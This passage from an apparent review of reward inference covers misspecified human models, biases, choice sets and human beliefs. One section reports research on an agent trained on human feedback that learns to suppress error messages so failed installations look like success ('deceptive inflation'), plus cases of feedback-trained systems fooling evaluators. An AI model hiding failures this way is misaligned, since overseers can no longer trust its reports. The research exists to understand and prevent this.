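Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward by a list of numbers θ, and the observer picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under the assumed model. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one. This is the average amount by which the assumed model's log-probabilities for the person's actions fall below the real ones, and it is 0 if the policies agree.

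Hong and colleagues first show that if the person chooses from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in θ. Suppose the person picks a number between 0 and 1. Their reward favours low numbers, but they wildly overrate a tiny interval around 1. Because the interval is so small, the person's policy is almost the same as the assumed one. But if the observer sees only one choice and it happens to be 1, they conclude that the person likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the bias has to affect precisely the actions that the observer sees.

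Under two assumptions, they prove that the error is limited:

E[ ‖θ_h − θ\*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

Here θ_h is the inferred reward and θ\* the true one. The first assumption is that exactly one θ fits the data best. The second is strong log-concavity, which means the log-probability of each action, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Hong and colleagues give a small grid that violates this condition, because moving up is optimal when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

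In the kitchen, let θ be how much better waiting is than the biscuit, and suppose it lies between −2 and 2. A person with θ = 0.8 would normally wait 69% of the time, but a slight temptation lowers this to 65%. An observer who ignores the temptation infers θ = 0.62, which is off by 0.18. The KL divergence is 0.0036 and c is about 0.09, so the bound limits the error to at most 0.28. The bound gets tighter as the observer's model improves.

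Hong and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the KL divergence for people who misjudge the environment or discount the future too heavily. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but they can be extremely loose. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 in a kitchen with two actions and rewards of up to 2, the bound is about 7, while the actual divergence is less than 0.0001.

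These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems. If the data single out one θ, the observer is not left to choose between (1, 2) and a pair like (90.2, 100), which removes the main problem with wrong discount factors. Hong and colleagues also measure error differently, using the ordinary distance, under which preferences of 0.02 and −0.02 are nearly the same. Skalse and Abate object that a unique best reward is rare in practice, that the ordinary distance can be small between rewards with opposite orderings, and that nobody has shown when to expect strong log-concavity. The first objection seems the most serious, since one environment almost never determines the whole reward. For people who are nearly indifferent, the ordinary distance arguably gives the more sensible answer, as long as the observer knows β.

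Hong and colleagues looked for sudden jumps in the reward error as the model got slightly worse, and found none. The error grew steadily with the KL divergence in three small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. In the grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, simulated players misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning the game.

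They also collected games from 10 real people, who tended to crash before moving far enough sideways because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players, then moved the observer's model step by step from near-optimal play towards that policy, and the inferred reward improved as they did so. This is encouraging, but each step was designed to bring the model closer to the right answer, whereas a psychologist's improvements might fix one bias and leave another. The observer also had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, so the experiments provide little evidence about rewards with many unknowns.

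Larger errors in the model can do a lot of harm. *Human irrationality* reports simulations in which an observer treated people with various biases as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This mistake made the inferred rewards far less accurate, whereas the type of bias mattered much less when the observer modelled it correctly. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away. The observer concludes that the distant reward is not much better than the nearby one.

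### Being wrong about the person's options

An observer can also have the right model of how people choose but be wrong about which options they are choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shop that sells an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull packet that contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

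Freedman and colleagues tested which mistakes of this kind do the most harm by simulating people demonstrating routes across four grids with patches of lava. The person picked the best route from a random set, while the robot assumed a different random set. Regret here is how much worse the robot does than one that knew the person's real options, so it can be negative if the mistake happens to help.

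The median regret was 0 for every type of mistake, but the averages differed widely. The average was close to 0 when the best route was both among the person's options and in the set the robot assumed they had. It was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all of the person's options and a better one that the person lacked. It rose to 2.06, with one case of almost 25, when the person lacked the best route and also had options that the robot did not know about. In that situation, the person may choose the least bad of several terrible routes, and that route may be the worst in the robot's set. The robot then concludes that the person wants to cross as much lava as possible, when they actually want to avoid it.

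Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. This makes the worst reversals less likely, but it would not help with the peanuts, where the robot assumed an option that the shopper had not noticed. The random sets are also unrealistic, as the researchers acknowledge, because people do not overlook options at random. Some mistakes are easy to detect. If the person does something that is not on the robot's list of options, the list must be wrong, and the robot can fall back on a safe default.

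## Modelling people's mistakes explicitly

Economists and machine-learning researchers still mostly infer preferences by assuming that people choose rationally apart from random shocks, as Rawat and Rust describe. Someone who gives in to the smell of biscuits 60% of the time doesn't fit this assumption, and an observer who treats the lapses as noise infers the wrong reward. Modelling the lapses should work better. But behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes, so the observer needs further information, and researchers have tried several kinds.

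### Naming the bias

The most direct approach is to pick a bias that psychologists have documented and build it into the model. A common choice is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + k × delay, where k measures their impatience. Each further step of delay takes away a smaller share of the value than the step before, whereas exponential discounting takes away the same share every time.

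Suppose a person has k = 1.5 and a reward of 1 for the biscuit and 2 for the meal. If they can have the biscuit now or the meal one step later, the biscuit is worth 1 to them and the meal 2/2.5 = 0.8, so they take the biscuit. If both options are three steps further away and the person has to order in advance, the biscuit is worth 1/5.5 = 0.18 and the meal 2/7 = 0.29, so they order the meal, but three steps later they will wish they had ordered the biscuit.

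No pair (a, b) explains both choices under exponential discounting. The first choice requires a > γb. In the second, both options lose value by the same factor γ³, so choosing the meal requires a < γb. Random noise doesn't help either, because the person would still have to favour the same option both times. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite a 1955 proof that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals, and experiments in which people make them.

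An observer who knows that k = 1.5 can infer from the reversal that the meal is worth between 1.27 and 2.5 biscuits. If k could be as high as 10, the meal might be worth up to 11 biscuits. Inference therefore depends on assuming both the form of the bias and its strength.

The observer also has to know how people deal with their own impatience. Skalse and Abate use the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive person doesn't anticipate this, so they buy the membership and never exercise. A sophisticated person anticipates it and doesn't buy. A resolute person buys and sticks to the plan. Someone who turns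 down a membership may therefore dislike exercise, or may expect that they wouldn't go.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) turned this into a working method. Its program compares many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planner, treats them as equally likely at first, and calculates how well each explains a person's movements. In one invented example, a walker eats at a doughnut shop twice, and once takes a long detour around a doughnut shop to eat at a vegetarian café. If the model allows only for noise, the inferred preference is for doughnuts. The program assigns a 59% probability to the walker preferring the café, because the detour makes sense for someone who is avoiding temptation.

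There was no true reward to check this against, so Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought that the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so it isn't clear that most people would agree. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen walks suggesting a taste for the café rated explanations for a single new walk, and they rated temptation highest. Another 71 people, who hadn't seen the earlier walks, wrote their own explanations and favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. The program gave a similar ranking. These results suggest that the program's inferences are somewhat like people's, but they don't show that the inferences are right. Evans and colleagues call finding a better standard a priority.

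Even the correct bias leaves a lot open. Suppose the observer knows that k = 1.5 and β = 1, and sees the person wait 45% of the time in the original kitchen. Then

0.4b − a = −0.2

The true pair (1, 2) satisfies this, but so does (0.2, 0), which describes someone who doesn't care about the meal. A machine that plans with an ordinary discount factor of 0.9 should wait under the first pair and take the biscuit under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly all environments where every episode ends after a limited number of steps. Unless the person's discounting over the first step matches the machine's, some other reward fits the behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies.

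More kitchens can remove this ambiguity if they are chosen well. If the meal takes zero, one or two steps, the person waits for it 73%, 45% and 38% of the time. Under the hyperbolic model, these figures give a = 1, b = 2 and k = 1.5. But an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.25 and rewards of 0.6 for the biscuit and 1.6 for the meal would behave identically in all three kitchens. To tell the two apart, the observer can delay the biscuit as well. If three steps are added before both options in the one-step kitchen, the hyperbolic person chooses the meal 53% of the time and the exponential one just under 50%, so the observer would need thousands of choices to be sure which model is right.

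### When a bias helps the observer

Like random mistakes, a bias that the observer understands can reveal preferences that rational behaviour does not. In the earlier example, a rational person waits for the meal under both (1, 2) and (−1, 2), so the observer can't tell the two rewards apart. A person who looks only at the next step takes the biscuit only if they like biscuits. Their choice therefore shows which of the two rewards is theirs, but it reveals nothing about how much they like the meal.

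*Human irrationality* tests how common this is by changing one part of a simulated person's planning at a time. For instance, an optimist overrates the chance of good outcomes, and a loss-averse person gives extra weight to bad ones. The simulations used 20 random environments with 10 states and two actions each, and the observer had to pick the true reward out of 64 candidates. After 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except loss aversion revealed more than rationality did at one or more strengths, but many other strengths of the same biases revealed less.

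The effect was large in a driving simulation with four candidate rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly whatever their reward, so the observer gave the true reward a probability of roughly 25%, which is no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if their reward strongly favoured speed. With three-step planners, the observer gave the true reward a probability of roughly 50%.

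Treating biased people as Boltzmann-rational, by contrast, could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed random noise. So did an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a limited planning horizon.

Confusing unrelated biases can be much worse. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine designed to help the student could then delete the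 draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

### Learning the bias from examples

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues investigated whether a machine could learn the planner from data instead. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. They first trained the network until its policies matched the behaviour of the people it was learning from. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the reward that made it reproduce a particular person's behaviour.

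This requires people to plan in the same way across similar tasks, which is plausible for two walks through the same town but less so for a walk and a tax return. That assumption isn't enough by itself, because a person could consistently pick the worst option. Shah and colleagues therefore tried adding one of two further assumptions. The first is that the person's reward is known for some of the tasks. The second is that the person is close to optimal, so the network is first trained to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted by further training.

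They tested both versions on 12 types of simulated people, who moved around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. The types included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted people, and overconfident and underconfident people, each with and without noise. Every experiment used 8,000 policies. In the version with known rewards, the machine was given the rewards for 7,000 policies and had to infer them for the other 1,000. The table shows the average share of the maximum reward that a machine earned by optimising the rewards it had inferred.

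| What the machine assumed | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| People are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| People plan consistently, and some rewards are known | 89.5% |
| People plan consistently and are close to optimal | 86.4% |
| People plan consistently | 2.6% |

The machine in the last row found almost nothing of value, yet it predicted people's actions best. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, it predicted 72.4% of their actions on new grids, while the machine that assumed near-optimality predicted 63.6%. It had learned a planner and a reward that together predicted actions well but were both wrong, which is the danger Christiano described.

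A neural network is flexible, but it loses some accuracy because it only approximates planning. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planning algorithm recovered a reward worth 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the network that learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, but their own figures seem less one-sided. Exact planning did very well as long as people were biased but not noisy. With two of the noisy types it scored less than 9%, and its average over all 12 types was 71.9%, well below both learned versions.

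*Supervised Reward Inference* trains a network to predict the reward of any state directly from a person's behaviour, without using a planner. The network learns from many examples of behaviour for which the reward is known. People don't have to be trying to achieve their goals. In one test, a simulated hand reached for the mirror image of its target. The training examples paired this wrong movement with the right reward, so the network learned to correct for the mirroring. Known rewards can thus distinguish a planner from its opposite, which behaviour alone cannot do.

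The paper also proves that, given enough data and a flexible enough network, the predicted reward approaches the probability-weighted average of the rewards that might explain the behaviour. As with perfect behaviour, optimising that average minimises the expected regret. The proof assumes that the new person comes from the same population as the training examples and that the labelled states cover everywhere the machine might go. In practice, when the labels missed some regions, the inferred reward could have false peaks there that the machine could exploit.

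The experiments used a simulated robot arm, with 30 trials for each setting. In one experiment, the network was given only gestures towards a target and had to infer a reward for picking up an object and putting it there. A robot that optimised the inferred reward scored 0.822, where 0 means the object got no closer on average and 1 means it was at the target throughout. A robot trained on the true reward scored 0.903. Three standard imitation methods scored about 0, unsurprisingly, because they had no labelled examples and treated the gestures as attempts to do the task.

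The main drawback is the number of labels needed. In a harder test, the hand drew a circle around the wrong place, and the robot only had to reach the right one. It scored 0.930 with 12.8 million labelled states, 0.780 with 32,000 and 0.495 with 8,000. When the robot had to pick up and place an object, it scored only 0.018 with 8,000 labels.

### Limiting how costly the mistakes are

A less demanding approach is to say nothing about what kind of mistakes people make and only limit how much the mistakes cost them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that several people share the same reward and that the observer has an upper limit εₖ for the loss of each person k. The observer then keeps every reward under which

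max J(π) − J(πₖ) ≤ εₖ

for all of these people. The scale has to be fixed as well, because otherwise any reward would meet the limits after being made small enough. Kim and colleagues fix it by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1.

In the kitchen example, we scale the rewards so that a + b = 1, which turns the true reward (1, 2) into (0.33, 0.67). One person always takes the biscuit, and the observer believes they lose at most 0.3 by doing so. Then 0.9b − a ≤ 0.3, so a is at least 0.32. A friend with the same tastes always waits, and the observer believes they lose nothing by waiting, so a is at most 0.47. Together, these bounds mean the meal is worth between 1.1 and 2.2 biscuits. A tight limit on the loss also rules out that someone always picks the worst option, since their loss would then be as large as possible.

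But a limit that is too tight excludes the true reward from the set. The first person really loses 0.27 by choosing the biscuit, so a limit of 0.1 would be too tight, because it would require a to be at least 0.42.

Riccardo Poiani and three colleagues had shown that imperfect experts can narrow down the reward, but their result required one perfect expert among them. Kim and colleagues prove that a group can be enough even if none of its members is close to optimal, provided that their behaviour covers enough of the environment and the limits are close to their actual losses. The observer recovers a set of rewards under which the best policy is optimal or nearly so, which is the loosest of the standards for a good enough reward. The reward of someone who doesn't care about anything still fits, so the method avoids it by picking the reward that most clearly separates the demonstrators from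 a policy the observer knows is bad.

In the main experiment, simulated people crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that offered short cuts. Each person knew about only one portal and walked past the others. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the highest possible score under the inferred reward. The shortfall was 0.389 when they inferred the reward from one person and 0.043 when they used 20. With a maximum entropy method, it barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever people do often, and 19 of the 20 people ignored any given portal.

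A test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave similar results. Five simulated demonstrators could each use one of five arithmetic tools and wrote dummy commands for the rest. The reward learned by the new method was higher for a fully correct answer than for an almost correct one 70.2% of the time on average, against 32.3% for maximum entropy. A reward that was the same for all answers would have scored 50%.

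Both tests suited the method because different people were ignorant of different things. If every visitor to the kitchen gives in to the biscuit, nobody demonstrates that waiting is better. If each visitor has a limit of 0.3, the observer is left with every a from 0.32 upwards, and the best option differs among these rewards.

### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. A new user of a film service may try several genres before finding out that they like thrillers most, and an observer who averages over their whole history will underestimate how much they like thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences by watching their actions, without seeing the rewards they receive. The paper is purely theoretical and includes no experiments with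 simulated or human subjects.

In the first model, the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then do almost as well as the person by always copying their latest choice, losing at most 1 more in total than the person does (if rewards lie between 0 and 1). As with a person who never makes mistakes, the observer learns the best option but not the reward, since someone who takes the biscuit every time may like everything equally.

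In the second model, the person chooses with Boltzmann noise, based on estimates of the rewards that gradually become correct. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option x so far, calls that share p(x), and calculates

R(x) = (1/β) × (log p(x) − average of log p) + constant

The constant depends on the sum of the rewards, and the observer has to assume both that sum and β. The early mistakes stay in the count but matter less as the visits add up. Suppose a newcomer to the kitchen thinks at first that waiting is worth no more than the biscuit, and finds out after 100 visits that it is worth 0.8 more. With β = 1, the newcomer waits 50% of the time before the discovery and 69% afterwards. The observer estimates the difference at 0.38 after 200 visits and 0.71 after 1,000.

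Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of choices, if the person's own estimates improve at that rate. The guarantee is weaker if the person rarely picks some of the options. When there are several states, the observer recovers the value of each action and must then work out the rewards from those values. As with people who have nothing left to learn, the observer infers the preferences from the noise that remains in the person's choices. This depends on the person's estimates eventually becoming correct, which may not happen for someone who never tries the meal.

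### Where the assumptions come from

For hyperbolic discounting, psychologists can supply the form of the bias and a range for k. But many of their experiments involve money, such as a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and it isn't obvious that the same k applies to biscuits. The experiments also can't determine whether the machine should help someone get the meal they wanted when ordering in advance or the biscuit they want at the counter. An observer who calls the choice of the biscuit a mistake is therefore making a normative assumption.

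The assumption that people are close to optimal comes from general experience, and its reliability depends on the task. Most people can find their way to a shop, but far fewer save sensibly for retirement. Setting the limits in Kim and colleagues' method requires similar judgements about each person. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking how well the resulting reward performs. But that check needs an independent standard of success, such as an examiner's marks, and the examiner then needs to know what the person wants.

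The easiest way for researchers to know people's rewards is to set them, for example by giving volunteers one point for a biscuit and two for a meal. But volunteers playing for points probably don't feel the temptation the researchers want to study, so a machine might learn a planner that people use only in experiments. For more complex goals, *Supervised Reward Inference* suggests watching people in ordinary life and having others label their goals, or estimating rewards from what people say or from their facial expressions. The observer then has to decide when to trust a label, a remark or a facial expression, which is the problem Armstrong faced with stated regret.

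Testing these methods on real people is difficult for the same reason. *Human irrationality* explains that researchers can't assign a volunteer a single bias and have no independent access to the volunteer's true reward. If they misjudge which biases affect the volunteer's behaviour and reports, the results won't reveal the mistake. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from simulations. The only human subjects were the judges in Evans and colleagues' experiments.

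*Human irrationality* suggests training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. The observer would then not have to guess the bias, because they had asked for it. Only user studies could show whether real people could keep this up consistently enough.

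## Separating what people want from what they believe

Suppose someone waits for a meal on Monday but takes a biscuit on Tuesday because they heard a rumour that the kitchen was closed. Their wants and their way of planning may be the same on both days, and they would make the same choice whether or not the rumour was true. An observer who doesn't know about the rumour will attribute Tuesday's choice to noise, temptation or a change of taste.

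### The same choice from different beliefs

Two people take the biscuit:

- One has the rewards (1, 2) and wrongly believes that the kitchen is closed, so the biscuit seems worth 1 and waiting 0.
- The other has the rewards (2, 1), knows that the kitchen is open and prefers the biscuit anyway.

A machine that knows the kitchen is open should wait if it serves the person with (1, 2), and take the biscuit if it serves the other person. The person with (1, 2) has sensible wants but a false belief, like the person who mixed up the two switches.

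Doubt alone can also mislead the observer. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 has rewards a = 1 for the biscuit and b = 2 for the meal, and thinks the meal will arrive with probability q = 0.5, though it always does. Their log-odds of waiting are 0.9qb − a = −0.1 if the meal takes one step and 0.81qb − a = −0.19 if it takes two. An observer who assumes the person is certain the meal will arrive infers from these log-odds that a = 1 and b = 1. A machine that optimises this reward takes the biscuit, which leaves the person 0.8 worse off than waiting one step for the meal. Observing choices with longer waits doesn't help separate q from b, because they always appear multiplied together.

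Rawat and Rust describe structural estimation, the economists' version of this task, as an attempt to infer both preferences and beliefs. The unknowns are the reward, the discount factor and the probabilities that the person assigns to the results of each action. The economist looks for the combination that makes the recorded choices most likely. If the person's beliefs are correct, the economist can estimate those probabilities from records of what followed each action, and then has only the reward and the discount factor to infer from the choices. If the beliefs may be wrong, the economist has to infer all three from the choices, which in the kitchen example determine only the product of q and b.

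The observer therefore needs information besides the choices, and the obvious way to get it is to ask the person how likely they think the meal is to arrive. If they say 50%, b must be 2. If they say 40%, b must be 2.5, so any error in the stated belief causes an error in the inferred reward. The observer could also let the person watch a few meals arrive. If the person then waits 69% of the time, the new log-odds of 0.8 give b = 2 without the observer having to ask about beliefs, as long as only the belief has changed.

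### Showing people the outcomes

Asking people to compare finished histories takes their forecasts out of the choice. Someone who thinks the kitchen is closed can still say whether they would rather have a biscuit now or a meal one step later. Developers of language models already fit rewards to comparisons of two answers, and the same formula works for histories if we replace the reward of an answer with β times the return G, the total discounted reward of a history. If we know β, we can calculate the difference between two returns from how often people prefer one history to the other. Joar Skalse and four colleagues proved in 2023 that enough comparisons determine all the returns up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

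This result assumes that people see everything that happened. An AI agent that browses websites and runs software does much of its work out of sight, and readers may miss mistakes even in an answer they can see. In an early experiment at OpenAI, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some approved clips in which the hand was between the ball and the camera and only appeared to grasp it.

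### An agent that hides an error

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a person who sees only part of each history, estimates the rest, and compares histories using those estimates. In the main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. The person sees only a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so that a failed installation doesn't show up in the log.

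Suppose installing the drivers is worth 1, installing CUDA another 10, a visible failure −5 and a hidden one −6. When the log shows only the drivers, the person thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failure.

| After installing the drivers | What the log shows | True return | Person's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
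| CUDA fails visibly | drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides it | drivers only | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stops | drivers only | 1 | −2 |

If CUDA installs half the time, trying openly is worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. Trying with errors suppressed is worth 3, but the person estimates it at 4.5. Ordinary training treats the person's estimates as true returns, so the agent learns to suppress errors. With these rewards, the person would have to be more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a failed installation before suppressing errors stopped raising the estimated return.

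Suspicion can also lead the agent to make a worse choice. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers, and the person is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping then looks worth −4.4 to the person. An open attempt is worth −2.5, and the person values it correctly, so the agent openly attempts an installation that will probably fail, because stopping would look like hiding a failure.

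Lang and colleagues call the first pattern deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that a policy produced by ordinary training shows at least one of them when three conditions hold: what happened fully determines what the person sees, the trained policy isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best to the person. Their examples are tiny and use simulated people, but other researchers have found that language models trained on human feedback can mislead people with little time or expertise into overrating the models' answers.

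### Working back through the person's beliefs

The observer could try to correct for what the person can't see. Lang and colleagues collect the person's beliefs in a matrix B, with a row for each possible observation and a column for each possible history. Each entry is the probability that the person gives to that history after that observation. In the row for the log that mentions only the drivers, stopping and a hidden failure each have 0.5 and every other history has 0. The person then compares observations by their expected returns:

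(B·G)(o) = Σ B(h | o) G(h), with the sum taken over all histories h

An observer who knows B can look for returns G that would have led to the person's choices. Some changes to G may cancel out in every row of B, so that no comparison can detect them. Mathematicians call the set of such changes the kernel of B, or ker B. Many of them don't matter, because no reward function could produce them: the same step has to earn the same reward in every history that contains it. If Γ is the matrix that turns rewards into returns, the changes that some reward function could produce form its image, im Γ. Lang and colleagues prove that the comparisons determine the returns up to a constant if and only if

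ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

which means that no change other than zero belongs to both sets.

The condition holds in a second installation task. The agent installs Python, worth 1, and then NumPy, a Python package worth another 5. This time a successful installation of NumPy is silent, so a log showing only Python may mean that NumPy was installed or that the agent never tried. A trusting person who is 90% sure of success values this log at 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. After ordinary training the agent stops once it has installed Python, since silence already looks like success. But an observer who knows that the person is 90% sure can recover NumPy's true value. Other, unambiguous logs show that Python alone is worth 1, so NumPy must be worth (5.5 − 1)/0.9 = 5.

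The condition fails in the CUDA task because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the person thinks the two cases are equally likely, a reward of 10 for either kind of success fits their choices, but so does a reward of 20 for success with suppression and 0 without it. Under the second pair of rewards, the agent should always suppress errors, so an observer who models the person's beliefs perfectly can still end up with an agent that hides its failures.

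Sometimes any policy is optimal for some reward that fits the feedback. Lang and colleagues say this happens in a choice among three actions, two of which look the same to the person. Suppose an assistant can summarise a report after reading it, summarise it from the title alone, or decline. The person values these at 4, −6 and 0 but can't tell the two summaries apart, and thinks each equally likely. The feedback shows only that a summary is worth −1 on average. The rewards (4, −6, 0), (−6, 4, 0) and (−1, −1, 0) all fit, and each makes a different action the best. However, the proof covers only one of the look-alike actions, and the claim doesn't hold for all values. If the average were above 0, at least one of the summaries would have to be better than declining, so declining couldn't be the best action.

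Modelling a person's beliefs can do more harm than ignoring them if the method chooses carelessly among the rewards that fit. When two actions look the same to the person and are equally good, ordinary training values both correctly, but a method that models beliefs may return a reward that strongly favours one of them. Lang and colleagues compared the two approaches in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. Modelling beliefs led to the best policy in three of them. In one of those three, the theory had predicted that the reward would remain ambiguous, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

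### How much the observer has to know about beliefs

Lang and colleagues prove that, if the condition holds, a small enough error in B causes an error in the inferred returns that is at most proportional to it. An observer who puts the trusting person's confidence at 80% instead of 90% values NumPy at 5.6 instead of 5. Errors in the transition probabilities can be much worse, since Skalse and Abate showed that an arbitrarily small one could reverse the inferred preferences. But the factor of proportionality for errors in B can be large. If the person is only 10% sure that silence means success and the observer assumes 5%, the observer values NumPy at 10 instead of 5.

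B is harder to obtain. It differs from person to person, and for a long task it would need a probability for every possible history after every possible log, which is not how people think. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace histories with features, such as how scary a story is or whether a piece of code is valid. A history's return is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the reward the person attaches to it. The person's feedback is the same sum for the features they believe are present. For simplicity, Lang and Forré mostly assume the person can state this sum as a number.

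In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories. The observer knows that she cares about rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons, and knows how much of each she perceives in every story. Her ratings of −3, 1, 0 and 4 give four equations, in which the unknowns are the weights she gives these four features. Solving them gives −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. The observer can therefore use just four ratings to predict what she will think of any other story.

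This approach can handle oversights if the observer knows about them. Suppose a reviewer rates several pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. Since they never knowingly rate a security hole, their ratings are consistent with any reward for security holes, even a large positive one. Now suppose they also rate a piece of code in which they do notice a hole. If they give it −7, and give the code with the missed hole 3 because it seems valid and otherwise unremarkable, the observer can infer that a security hole is worth −10. The reviewer is still wrong about the code with the missed hole, but the observer now knows how they would rate it if they noticed the hole. More generally, the ratings determine all returns if the features of every possible history are a weighted sum of the feature lists that the person had in mind when rating.

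Nobody has a full list of the features that people care about, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement further. One belief model covers another if, for every reward in the narrower model, some reward in the broader one gives the same returns for all histories and the same feedback for all observations. Suppose Alice thinks in terms of scariness, while the observer's model has monsters and darkness as separate features. If her sense of scariness is a weighted sum of the two, both for what a story contains and for what she notices in it, the observer's model covers hers, and the observer doesn't need to know that she thinks in terms of scariness.

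Lang and Forré prove that if the covering model leaves no ambiguity, every reward in it that fits the feedback gives the correct returns. But a broader model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. With five features instead of four, Alice's four ratings no longer remove all the ambiguity, so she has to rate at least one more story.

One proposal is to build the covering model from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on very broad data. Sparse autoencoders provide some evidence for this approach. They translate a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and the translation is linear, as covering requires. The proposal is preliminary, and covering also requires the same translation to work for the person's beliefs. A network that accurately represented the code, including its security hole, would misrepresent the reviewer's beliefs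 unless it also represented what the reviewer overlooks.

### Histories that stop too early

When people compare unfinished histories, their choices again depend on what they expect to happen next. A chess player who compares two positions after ten moves is thinking about who will win. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly and gets a reward of −1 for each step. One clip shows it moving one step to the left edge, and another shows it taking two steps elsewhere. If people counted only the reward so far, they should all prefer the shorter clip. But people who think the left edge is a dead end may well prefer the longer one. People who believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right near the treasure, will prefer the move to the edge.

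An alternative model scores each step by its advantage, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available. This captures people's forecasts, but it can lead to the wrong reward when those forecasts are wrong. If the grid doesn't wrap around and the observer assumes the person knows this, the only way to explain a preference for the left edge is a large reward for going there.

Marklund and Van Roy propose that people add up the reward so far and the future reward they expect from the last state:

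score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

They call this the bootstrapped return. V contains the person's beliefs and may be completely wrong, but comparisons can separate it from r. Suppose the person's choices imply that a one-step clip ending at the left edge scores 3 more than a two-step clip ending elsewhere. Now compare two clips that both end at the left edge, one with one step and the other with three. V cancels out, so if the shorter clip scores 2 more, each step must lower the score by 1. In the original pair, then, 1 point of the difference comes from the saved step and 2 come from the person's belief that the left edge is a better place to end up.

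The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the person's preferences between endless histories, and between gambles over them, must fit some reward function. Second, the person must prefer one unfinished history to another exactly when they would prefer the endless histories they imagine following from it. They must imagine the same policy and transition probabilities in every case, and these must make the long-run future independent of the starting point. If both assumptions hold, some pair of r and V explains all the person's choices, and in every such pair r ranks endless histories as the person does.

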